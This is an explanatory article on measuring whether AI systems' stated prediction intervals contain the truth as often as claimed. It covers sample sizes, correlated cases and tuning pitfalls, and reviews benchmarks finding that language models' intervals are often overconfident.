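# Interval coverage as a test of an AI system's stated uncertainty, and what 95% coverage misses in the tails

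## What is a 95% prediction interval, and what does counting hits test?

A prediction interval is a range stated to contain a future or unseen value with a given probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 95% probability that tomorrow's highest temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees. Anyone who records such forecasts can check them once the outcomes are known. Out of many 95% intervals, about 95% should contain the true value. Coverage is the share that actually do. Measuring it is one of the simplest tests of stated uncertainty, and researchers now use it on several kinds of AI systems, from programs that extend a series of past measurements to chatbots that predict economic figures.

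Here is the count on a small scale, with invented numbers. Each morning a model forecasts how many patients will arrive at a hospital's emergency department that day, and gives a 95% interval. After twenty days the record looks like this:

| Day | 95% interval | Arrivals | Day | 95% interval | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112–156 | 131 | 11 | 109–153 | 126 |
| 2 | 108–150 | 144 | 12 | 117–163 | 142 |
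| 3 | 105–149 | 117 | 13 | 125–173 | **187** |
| 4 | 110–152 | 128 | 14 | 121–167 | 135 |
| 5 | 118–164 | 160 | 15 | 114–158 | 149 |
| 6 | 124–172 | 139 | 16 | 108–152 | 113 |
| 7 | 120–168 | 151 | 17 | 104–148 | 130 |
| 8 | 113–157 | 122 | 18 | 111–153 | 138 |
| 9 | 107–151 | 151 | 19 | 119–165 | 127 |
| 10 | 106–148 | 133 | 20 | 126–174 | 158 |

Nineteen of the twenty outcomes lie inside their intervals, so they count as hits. Day 9 is a hit because arrivals equalled the upper bound, and the usual definition includes both ends of the interval. Day 13 is a miss, meaning that the outcome fell outside its interval. The nominal level is the 95% that the model attached to its intervals in advance. The empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that turned out to be hits, here 19/20, which also happens to be 95%.

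For N forecasts, write l and u for the lower and upper bounds and y for the outcome. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\mathbf{1}(l_1 \le y_1 \le u_1) + \dots + \mathbf{1}(l_N \le y_N \le u_N)}{N}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of hits. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses this formula to grade language models on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The outcomes have to be held out, meaning nobody used them to fit the model or set the widths of its intervals. With only twenty outcomes, luck alone could easily have moved the count by a hit or two.

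### Why one interval proves nothing

The record doesn't show whether the interval for day 13 was a bad one. A sound method for producing 95% intervals should miss about one day in twenty, so a single miss is no evidence against it. The hit on day 1 is no evidence in its favour either, since intervals of 130–132 and 0–10,000 would both have contained that day's 131 patients.

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who built the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, held that the 0.95 belongs to the rule that turns data into bounds, not to any particular pair of calculated bounds. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he gave an example in which the calculated bounds are 1 and 3. The probability that the true value lies between them is zero if that value is 5 and one if it is 2, so it is 0.95 in neither case. The 0.95 means that someone who uses the rule systematically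 will be right about 95% of the time.

Neyman added that the problems need not resemble each other, so it is reasonable to count intervals for silver shortages and election results together. His rule, though, has a 95% chance of covering the true value in each problem, whatever that value is. An empirical count over mixed problems measures only average coverage.

Forecasts of future events differ a little from his case. On the morning of day 13, many people would say there was a 95% chance of between 125 and 173 arrivals that day. That statement makes sense, but one day gives only one hit or miss, and testing coverage takes many days.

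### Three intervals with similar names

Neyman's intervals were confidence intervals, which are easy to mix up with prediction intervals. A confidence interval brackets a fixed unknown quantity, usually called a parameter, such as the hospital's long-run average number of arrivals per day, while a prediction interval brackets a new observation, such as the number who will arrive tomorrow. If the days are roughly alike and independent, twenty days of records are enough to estimate the hospital's average to within about five patients either way, and a thousand days to within about one. But the prediction interval for tomorrow stays about 45 patients wide however long the record grows, because daily arrivals vary that much.

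A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, called the prior, updates it with the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. The range expresses a belief about the particular case, and it is only as good as the prior and the model behind it. Neyman accepted the calculation where the unknown itself varies by chance, as true blood sugar does from one clinic patient to the next, but he objected that the distribution of those true values is unknown and hard to establish. Bayesian methods can also produce a range for tomorrow's arrivals, which is a prediction interval and can be tested by counting hits in the same way.

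Counting hits requires a true value that can eventually be observed. Nobody ever observes a long-run average, so researchers who want the coverage of a confidence interval usually turn to simulated data, where they have set the true value themselves. However, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* that real problems rarely come with a known data-generating function. Prediction intervals are easier to check on real data because the outcomes they predict are eventually observed.

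### Calibration and sharpness

In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues define a method as calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p. A 95% interval is a special case in which p is 0.95 and the event is the outcome falling inside the interval.

Undercoverage, or coverage below the nominal level, means that the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. Overcoverage means that the intervals are too wide and the forecaster is underconfident, which is also an error. If the hospital's "95%" intervals really contained 99.9% of outcomes, a manager who staffed up to the upper bound would be paying most days for nurses with nothing to do, believing the risk of running short was far larger than it was. Wibbeke and colleagues regard coverage very close to the nominal level, or marginally above it, as ideal,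 and coverage much above it as a sign of underconfidence.

Anyone can get high coverage by making the intervals wider. Qin and Andriushchenko give the extreme case of a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" and scores 100%. Forecasters therefore also look at sharpness, which is how narrow, and so how informative, the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, observe that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a tester can measure it before any outcome is known, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. They advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

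A simulation from the same paper shows why width matters even among forecasters with perfect coverage. Each day the simulation draws a number μ, which represents the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who can see μ gives the 95% interval μ ± 1.96, which is 3.92 wide. For a forecaster who knows only the long-run record, the two sources of variation add up to a variance of 2, so the 95% interval is 0 ± 2.77 every day, which is 5.54 wide. Both forecasters' intervals cover 95% of outcomes in the long run, so counting hits would not reveal that the second forecaster's are 41% wider.

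### How AI systems state their uncertainty

The emergency-department model gave two bounds and a probability. AI systems also state uncertainty in other forms, and an evaluator must convert some of them to intervals before counting hits.

A language model can write an interval directly in its answer. *QuantSightBench* prompts the model for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a stated probability, and counts hits using the answer unchanged. Without a stated probability, a tester could still count how often the intervals contain the truth, but would have no nominal level to compare the result with. For example, when Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, it answered 4.76 million and added an unrequested range of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, which it described only as plausible.

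Forecasting models more often output quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below one time in ten. *Pythia* (2026) describes a family of time-series models that give nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the outer two form an 80% interval. *TinyCast* (2026) reports the coverage of another such model from its quantiles in the same way. Language models can supply quantiles too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asks them for a mean and quantiles for the results of economic experiments, and also takes the 10th and 90th percentiles as an 80% interval. A tester can count hits directly for any interval whose endpoints are among the quantiles, but nine quantiles from 10% to 90% contain no 95% interval. To get one, the tester must either ask for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles or assume a shape for the tails. A full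 probability distribution gives an interval at any level.

Some systems produce samples, from which a tester can build an interval. Weather services run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points, and a researcher can ask a language model the same question a thousand times. Dropping the lowest 25 and the highest 25 of the thousand answers leaves a range that can serve as a 95% interval. Because the tester built the interval, counting hits tests both the samples and the decision to treat them as a probability distribution. That decision is questionable for a language model, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer a thousand times, which would produce a very narrow interval that misses the true value.

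Interval coverage cannot test a single probability that an event will happen, because there is no interval and the outcome is not a quantity. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other leading language models gave a probability of "yes" for questions that later resolved as yes or no. The nearest equivalent test is to gather all the events that a model rated at about 70% and see whether about 70% of them happened. Like interval coverage, this tests calibration and needs many cases.

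### From Neyman to PICP

In Neyman's theory, 95% coverage follows from mathematics once the statistician knows how chance operates in the problem. Forecasters of sales or unemployment seldom know that, so they have had to measure coverage. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, measured it on the 1,001 data series of the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods. (Their title uses an older, looser name for prediction intervals.) The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share on the data used to fit each method, but much higher on the forecasts. The intervals were therefore too narrow for new data, and this held for the great majority of series, methods and forecasting horizons. This is a strong argument for testing coverage on held-out outcomes.

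*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on a later round of the contest, with 100,000 series and 61 methods, which added prediction intervals to the single-number forecasts it evaluated. The organisers ranked the intervals by a score that combines width with the size of the misses. Alongside the score, they published the gap between each method's coverage and 95%, as the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains. The two most accurate methods also specified their 95% intervals correctly. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, they were the first methods the organisers knew of to do so, and earlier methods had underestimated the uncertainty considerably.

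In machine learning, the same count is usually called prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. The term was in use by 2006, when it appeared among the keywords of *Machine learning approaches for estimation of prediction interval for the model output*. Wibbeke and colleagues describe it as one of the simplest and most common ways to judge a model's uncertainty estimates. Despite its name, PICP is an observed fraction, hits divided by cases, as in the hospital table.

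### Six models of London homes

*Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (Bai, Tsion and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of a hit count with a good result. The researchers trained six families of machine-learning model to predict two official ratings of homes in Westminster, one reflecting energy cost and the other carbon emissions, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The models used 17 facts from each home's energy certificate, such as its age, floor area and wall type. The researchers based the intervals on each model's errors on similar homes, then corrected the widths using a separate set of homes. They tested the intervals on 15,512 held-out homes, none of them in a building used during development.

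All six families came close to the nominal levels. Their 90% intervals covered 88.1% to 89.6% of the energy-cost ratings and 88.3% to 90.8% of the emissions ratings. Their 95% intervals covered 94.0% to 94.8% of the energy-cost ratings.

The six methods have similar coverage, and the small differences between them are misleading. For emissions, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had higher coverage than CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, but a worse interval score. This score adds to each interval's width a penalty proportional to the distance of any miss, so lower is better. The random forest scored 30.18 and CatBoost 26.50. The random forest's 90% intervals were 20.82 points wide on average, and CatBoost's were 17.45. Subtracting these widths from the scores leaves average penalties of about 9.4 for the random forest and 9.1 for CatBoost. So although the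 random forest had wider intervals and missed less often, its misses added up to slightly more distance.

Bai and colleagues did not test the ranges a council would plan with. They estimate that roof insulation would save about £203 a year per suitable home, with a range of £176 to £229. This range describes the change from insulating a roof, and the study has no record of what such homes saved afterwards, so there are no outcomes to count. The researchers say that these ranges have no validated coverage, even though they look just like the intervals that were tested.

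## How many held-out cases does the check need?

The hospital model's record of 19 hits in 20 days is far too short to establish that its coverage is 95%. We can work out how many days would be enough by treating each forecast as the toss of a biased coin.

Suppose every interval has the same probability p of containing its outcome, whatever happens in the other cases. Score a hit as 1 and a miss as 0. A single score then has variance p(1−p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of hits in n cases has variance np(1−p), and the share of hits has variance p(1−p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the coverage a tester observes and the true coverage:

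$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.95, the standard error is about 0.218/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases. The table shows the typical range of scores for a method with true coverage of 95%. The ranges come from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of misses, and they leave out at most 2.5% of the probability at either end.

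| Cases | Expected misses | Standard error (percentage points) | Typical number of misses | Typical empirical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.9 | 0–3 | 85%–100% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 1–10 | 90%–99% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.69 | 37–64 | 93.6%–96.3% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 458–543 | 94.6%–95.4% |

A study can calculate the standard error of a coverage estimate and still not use it to interpret the result. Tam (2026), in *National Versus Domain*, ran 200 simulated labour-force surveys and gave the standard error as about 1.5 points, or a band of 3 points either way. In one scenario, the 95% intervals for unemployment covered the truth in 87% of runs. That is more than five standard errors below 95%, so chance is not a plausible explanation, yet Tam describes the result as not significantly different from 95%.

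A large test has the opposite problem, because it can detect shortfalls too small to matter. Among the six models of London homes, the lowest coverage for 95% intervals on the energy-cost rating was 94.0%, on 15,512 homes. If the homes' errors were independent, that is more than five standard errors below 95%, so the shortfall is almost certainly real, though few users of the intervals would care about one percentage point.

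### Putting an interval on the estimate

The table starts from a known true coverage. A tester instead has a count of hits and needs to know which true coverages could plausibly have produced it. The textbook answer, the Wald interval, puts the observed coverage into the formula above and goes 1.96 standard errors either way. For 19 hits out of 20, it runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, but coverage can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, its width is zero, which would mean that 20 hits prove the method never misses.

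Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval is unreliable even in large samples, and worst when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. With a true proportion of 0.005 and 592 cases, the nominal 95% interval contains the true proportion only 79.2% of the time. Coverage tests usually involve proportions near 1. If a method's true coverage is 95% and the tester has 100 cases, the interval will include 95% in about 88% of tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found a smaller shortfall in simulated AI benchmarks with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

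The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It keeps every value of p for which the observed coverage lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving for p, with p̂ for the observed coverage and z = 1.96, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the hospital's 19 hits out of 20, this range runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. For 20 out of 20, it would run from 83.9% to 100%. In the 100-case example above, the range includes the true coverage of 95% in about 97% of tests.

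The main alternative is the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly. It gives 75.1% to 99.9% for the hospital. Its coverage never falls below the nominal level, but it is often much wider than necessary, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative". For 40 cases or fewer they recommend Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval, and Bowyer and colleagues give similar advice for AI tests. The bootstrap, another common choice, repeatedly resamples the test results to see how much the estimate varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against it for AI tests with fewer than 100 cases.

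### Telling 93% from 95%

The number of held-out cases needed depends on how small a shortfall in coverage the tester wants to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a shortfall of a given size, and 80% is a common target.

Take a method that states 95% and really covers 93%. The tester rejects the 95% claim if the observed coverage is more than 1.96 standard errors below it, where the standard error is 0.218/√n. The results will actually centre on 93%, with a slightly larger standard error of 0.255/√n. For 80% of them to fall below the cut-off, the cut-off has to sit 0.84 of these larger standard errors above 93%. The two distances together must fill the gap of 0.02:

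$$0.02 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.218 + 0.84 \times 0.255}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives √n ≈ 32.1, so n is about 1,030. Telling 94% from 95% takes about 3,900 cases, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Larger gaps take fewer cases. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, puts the minimum at about 150 cases for telling 99% from 95% with the same power.

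With small samples, failing to reject 95% coverage is only weak evidence for it. If a tester with 100 cases passes any method whose observed coverage is between 90% and 99%, the range in the table, a method with 93% true coverage would pass 91% of the time. A method with 90% true coverage, which misses twice as often as it should, would still pass 58% of the time. With 20 cases, even a method that misses four times as often as it should would pass 41% of the time.

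Pernot tested published 95% intervals for the zero-point energies of 99 molecules. The intervals covered 91 of the 99 values, or 92%, which he correctly reports as not significantly different from 95%. However, the Wilson interval for the coverage runs from 84.9% to 95.8%, so the data are also compatible with a miss rate of 15%, three times the nominal rate. He warns that splitting a test set into small subsets makes each test more permissive and can give a false impression of good calibration.

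### Higher levels and clean records

Checking intervals at higher nominal levels takes more cases because misses are rarer. Detecting a miss rate twice the nominal rate with 80% power takes about 185 cases for 95% intervals, 980 for 99% intervals and 9,900 for 99.9% intervals. In each of these tests, a method with correct coverage would be expected to miss nine or ten times. The number of misses limits the test, and a thousand cases at the 99.9% level would produce about one.

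Sometimes there are none at all. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1−q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1−q) is close to −q when q is small, gives

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299, and below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. A single miss raises the last figure to about 4,740. Medical researchers use an approximation of the zero-miss calculation, called the rule of three, for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. Even a method that misses once in 2,000 cases on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. This is one reason estimates of rare harms are hard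 to check by counting.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as an age band, with n as the size of the subgroup. If 3,000 forecasts had no misses but only 100 of them were for winter days, the upper bound on the winter miss rate is 3%, not 0.1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question, for any count of zero, of how thoroughly anyone looked.

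### When the tosses are not independent

Everything so far assumes that hits and misses are independent of one another. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) give an example in which this assumption fails completely.

In their example, the true relationship is a straight line through the origin, f(x) = ax, and a statistician estimates the slope a from noisy data. The procedure for building a 95% confidence interval for a is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two ends of the interval by x gives a confidence interval for the height of the line at any point x. If these intervals are tested at 10,000 points, they all contain the true height when the interval for the slope contains a, and they all miss it otherwise (leaving aside x = 0, where the height is known). The test set therefore scores either 100% or 0%.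 Over many repetitions with new training data, 95% of the scores would be 100%, so the average would be right, but the 10,000 points in any one test set provide only one independent trial of the procedure.

These are confidence intervals for the line. Coverage is usually much more stable for prediction intervals for new observations, because each observation has its own noise. If that noise is large compared with the error in the line, hits and misses are nearly independent. Sluijterman and colleagues ran a simulation with a curved relationship and 1,000 test points. The coverage of prediction intervals stayed very close to nominal in all 100 repetitions, while the coverage of confidence intervals for the curve varied a lot.

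Most real test sets lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose 1,000 forecasts come from 50 hospitals, 20 from each, and write ρ for the correlation between the scores of two forecasts from the same hospital. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same standard error. For groups of equal size m it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The effective sample size ranges from the full 1,000 when ρ = 0 to 50, one for each hospital, when ρ = 1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 345. This raises the standard error from 0.69 to 1.17 percentage points, so telling 93% coverage from 95% takes about 3,000 forecasts. Misses that cluster in time can shrink the effective sample in the same way, and banks have special tests for them.

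Real AI benchmarks show effects of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping of questions made the standard error about three times as large. By the arithmetic above, the 9,622 questions are worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. Miller was measuring accuracy, but the same calculation works for hits and misses. The calculation needs many groups, though. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal-theory intervals adjusted for grouping still had the wrong coverage when the data set was small. Asking a language model the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent cases either, so the software library *evalci* (2026) treats repeated answers as a group.

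Collecting more cases does not reduce an error that all the cases share. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied AI evaluations whose results depend on the wording of the prompt and on which model acts as judge. As the number of items grew, the usual 95% intervals narrowed around a value that was still off by the shared error, so they contained the truth less often. In two applications where language models did the rating, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Testing a language model on 1,000 forecasting questions with one prompt has the same problem if the aim is to judge the model and not that prompt.

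### Tuning until the coverage looks right

A held-out set is no longer held out once someone uses it to adjust the intervals. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that when a model predicts a single number, its developers can often get close to the desired coverage on unseen data by changing the settings. One method they tested has a setting for the amount of noise in the data, which the developer can raise if coverage is too low.

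Suppose a developer widens all of a model's intervals by a common factor until exactly 95 of 100 held-out outcomes fall inside. The count is then 95% by construction, however poor the model is. If a new case resembles the old ones, the factor needed to cover its outcome is equally likely to fall in any of 101 positions among theirs, and 95 of those positions are within the chosen width. True coverage therefore averages 95/101, or 94.1%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points across tuning sets. The average loss is small because the developer adjusted only one setting, but finding out whether this particular model's coverage is 96% or 91% requires fresh cases.

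Reporting the best of several methods has a similar effect. A method with true coverage of 90% has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more on 100 cases. If a team tests ten such methods, each on its own 100 cases, the chance that at least one scores that high is 45%. Testing all ten on the same cases would lower that figure, since their misses would overlap, but the best score would still overstate true coverage on average.

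Choosing the narrowest intervals is a subtler version of this, and it can reduce coverage even if every candidate is valid. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set interval widths so that average coverage is guaranteed under stated assumptions. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) notes that picking the smallest of several valid sets can void the guarantee. The smallest set may be too small by chance. According to *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024), coverage also suffers when a researcher uses the same held-out data to choose a model and to set its interval widths. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) describes the simple remedy of choosing on one part of the data and recomputing the interval on another. This leaves fewer cases for each step, which is a problem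 when data are scarce, and both of the later papers propose ways to avoid the extra split.

### What a coverage report should state

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published AI benchmark papers report any statistics. For a coverage figure, readers need at least the following:

- The number of cases and the number of misses, since "95%" could mean 19 out of 20 or 9,500 out of 10,000.
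- An interval on the estimated coverage, and the method behind it.
- How the testers sampled the cases, and which wider population the result is meant to describe, if any. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger universe of similar ones, which carries more uncertainty.
- Whether the cases are independent. If they come in groups, the report should give the number of groups and a standard error that allows for them.
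- What the developers tuned or selected using the same data, and how many methods they tried. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

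## How often do AI systems' stated intervals contain the truth?

Most tests since late 2025 have found that language models' stated intervals contain the truth much less often than they should. The shortfalls are usually tens of percentage points, on hundreds of questions or more, so chance can't explain them. The newest models still have this problem on some tasks, though on at least one task the best of them do not.

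### Contest questions for small models

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer key gives only a power of ten, here 10¹³. The model replies with two whole numbers, the exponents of its lower and upper bounds, so 11 and 14 would mean "between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴".

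The main tests used small, inexpensive models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave these results on 500 test questions:

| Stated level | Coverage | Stated miss rate | Actual miss rate | Actual ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 10% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 95% | 59% | 5% | 41% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 64% | 1% | 36% | 36 |

The standard error of each coverage figure is about 2.2 percentage points, so all three are consistent with a constant coverage of about 62%. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer, so the gap between stated and actual coverage grew. Averaged over the models, intervals stated at 99% contained the answer 65% of the time.

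Some of the misses may be due to the test rather than the models. The answer key consists of estimates, including one for the total weight of the world's ants, which nobody has measured. The prompt also limited replies to under 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for working. But neither point explains why coverage stayed flat, because substantially wider intervals at the 99% level would have contained more of the answers, including disputed ones.

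Epstein and colleagues offer an explanation that they call the perception tunnel. Suppose the evidence available to the model implies some probability distribution for the answer. According to the hypothesis, the model uses only a slice of that distribution for each reply and treats the slice as if it were the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position varies at random from one reply to the next. If the model then reports the central 95% of its slice, the interval holds only 95% of β. So if the full distribution is itself well calibrated, a stated level c produces

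$$\text{coverage} = c \times \beta$$

As c approaches 100%, coverage levels off at β. Setting β to 0.65 gives predicted coverages of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three levels in the table. The last two are close to the observed figures, and the first is about two standard errors too low.

This is a conjecture, which the paper introduces as an assumption. The coverage figures support it only weakly, because a model that ignored the percentage in the prompt and always gave the same sort of range would fit them about as well. Repeating each question many times could distinguish the two explanations. If the slice moves from one repetition to the next, the bounds should scatter. Epstein and colleagues prove that, in that case, the 2.5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 97.5% quantile of the upper bounds would converge on the correct 95% interval, whatever the value of β. If the model gives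 the same narrow range each time, repetition would not improve the interval. Epstein and colleagues do not report running this experiment.

GPT-4o-mini's written intervals left out information contained in its token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities can serve as a distribution over the exponent of the answer. Intervals built from them covered 85%, 89% and 90% of answers at the three confidence levels. This coverage was still too low, especially at 99%, but it was much closer to the nominal levels than the coverage of the written intervals. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to nominal.

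### Statistics that nobody has published

A model may have seen the answer to a contest question during training. To avoid this, *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 178 new statistics computed from public health surveys, job adverts and company records. Most describe a group defined by randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. These statistics probably appear nowhere in the training data, so the model has to reason from related facts.

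The models in this test gave probability distributions rather than intervals. Each model chose the shape of a distribution for the statistic and set its parameters. Renda and colleagues scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole distribution lies from the true value. Lower scores are better. For comparison, they scored the estimate that a statistician could make from five randomly chosen records. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini was 2.42 times this baseline on jobs, 1.17 times on health, and about the same on companies. Across the six models and three subjects, only one result beat the baseline, by 1%.

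So these models' distributions for a group were roughly as informative as a sample of five people or five job adverts, and often less. They were still useful as a starting point. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with five real records, the result was closer to the truth than the records alone in about 70% of cases. But the score mixes accuracy with calibration, so a bad score doesn't show whether a distribution was too narrow or in the wrong place.

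In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs and give a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. Larger models had higher coverage, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

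When the researchers raised the reasoning effort, the intervals pooled over the models became wider relative to the estimates, but coverage did not change significantly. Part of the problem was that some estimates were too far from the truth for slightly wider intervals to help. On questions about percentages in an American health survey, the median answer was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%.

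Hobor and colleagues say the intervals would have to grow by a factor of 2 to 5, but their formula implies a factor of 4 to 10. It multiplies the full width of the original interval by a number between 2 and 5, then extends the new interval by that amount on each side of the estimate.

The wording of the questions may account for some of these very low figures. One published example is a request for a "95% confidence interval" for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness". To a statistician, that phrase usually means a survey's sampling error, which would be about two points either way if 10% of 1,000 respondents had the trait. A model that answered in this sense would give a much narrower range than one describing its own uncertainty about the figure. The example also doesn't define "extremely high", and the true percentage depends heavily on the cut-off.

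### Forecasts of news events

The 1,000 questions in *QuantSightBench* concern outcomes that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Qin and Andriushchenko used only models whose training data ended before September 2025, and let them search about 320,000 news articles from earlier in the year. They asked the models for 90% intervals, but none of the eleven reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%.

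The Wilson interval for the best result is 76.5% to 81.5%, so even that model's intervals clearly miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level implies. The order of the top three models is less certain because their scores differ by only one to three standard errors. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally had higher coverage than older ones.

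Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10. For answers above 100,000, most models' intervals contained less than 65%, and several models' contained less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models have trouble with scale. The kind of question may also matter, because a quantity in the hundreds of thousands is more likely to be a sum of money or a population than a count of goals or seats, and may be harder to predict even in relative terms.

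Coverage also fell with the number of retrieval steps, from about 86% after one step to 65% after five. The model decides when to stop searching, and it stops early when the answer is easy to find, so the questions that needed five searches were probably harder from the start. One easy question was how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The crash happened in June, so the articles already contained a figure close to the final one. The drop in coverage therefore doesn't show that searching made the forecasts worse. When Qin and Andriushchenko compared the same models with and without the search tool, those with it generally did better, especially models with openly available weights.

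Two other experiments bear on FermiEval's finding that the stated level hardly matters. In the first, three models were asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. They widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, so the gap between stated and actual coverage grew. In the second, the prompt gave no level, and coverage dropped from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These larger models respond to the percentage in the prompt, but too weakly.

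Reasoning effort made more difference here than in the study by Hobor and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage was highest at medium effort, at 78.4%, and fell to 76.0% at high effort. Extra reasoning may help more with news forecasts than with questions about obscure statistics because a forecast gives the model more facts to weigh.

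### Effects estimated from data

In the tests so far, the models mostly judged their own uncertainty, but in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) they could calculate it. The researchers generate small artificial worlds, each with hidden rules of cause and effect, a story describing them, and a table of data that follows the rules. An AI agent reads the story, writes code to analyse the data, and estimates how much one thing changes another, with a 95% confidence interval. The researchers know the true effects because they set the rules.

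Twelve agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took each of two exams three times. Those two models are far more capable than the models in FermiEval. Of the agents' 2,231 nominal 95% intervals, 39% contained the true effect. Coverage was 56% on the exam whose make-up follows real datasets and 37% on the deliberately hard one. GLM 5.3 had the highest coverage, and GPT-6 Astra's was 46%.

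The 2,231 intervals are far from independent, because they come from at most 73 tasks, each attempted up to 36 times. But even 73 independent cases would give a standard error of less than six points, much smaller than the 56-point shortfall from 95% coverage.

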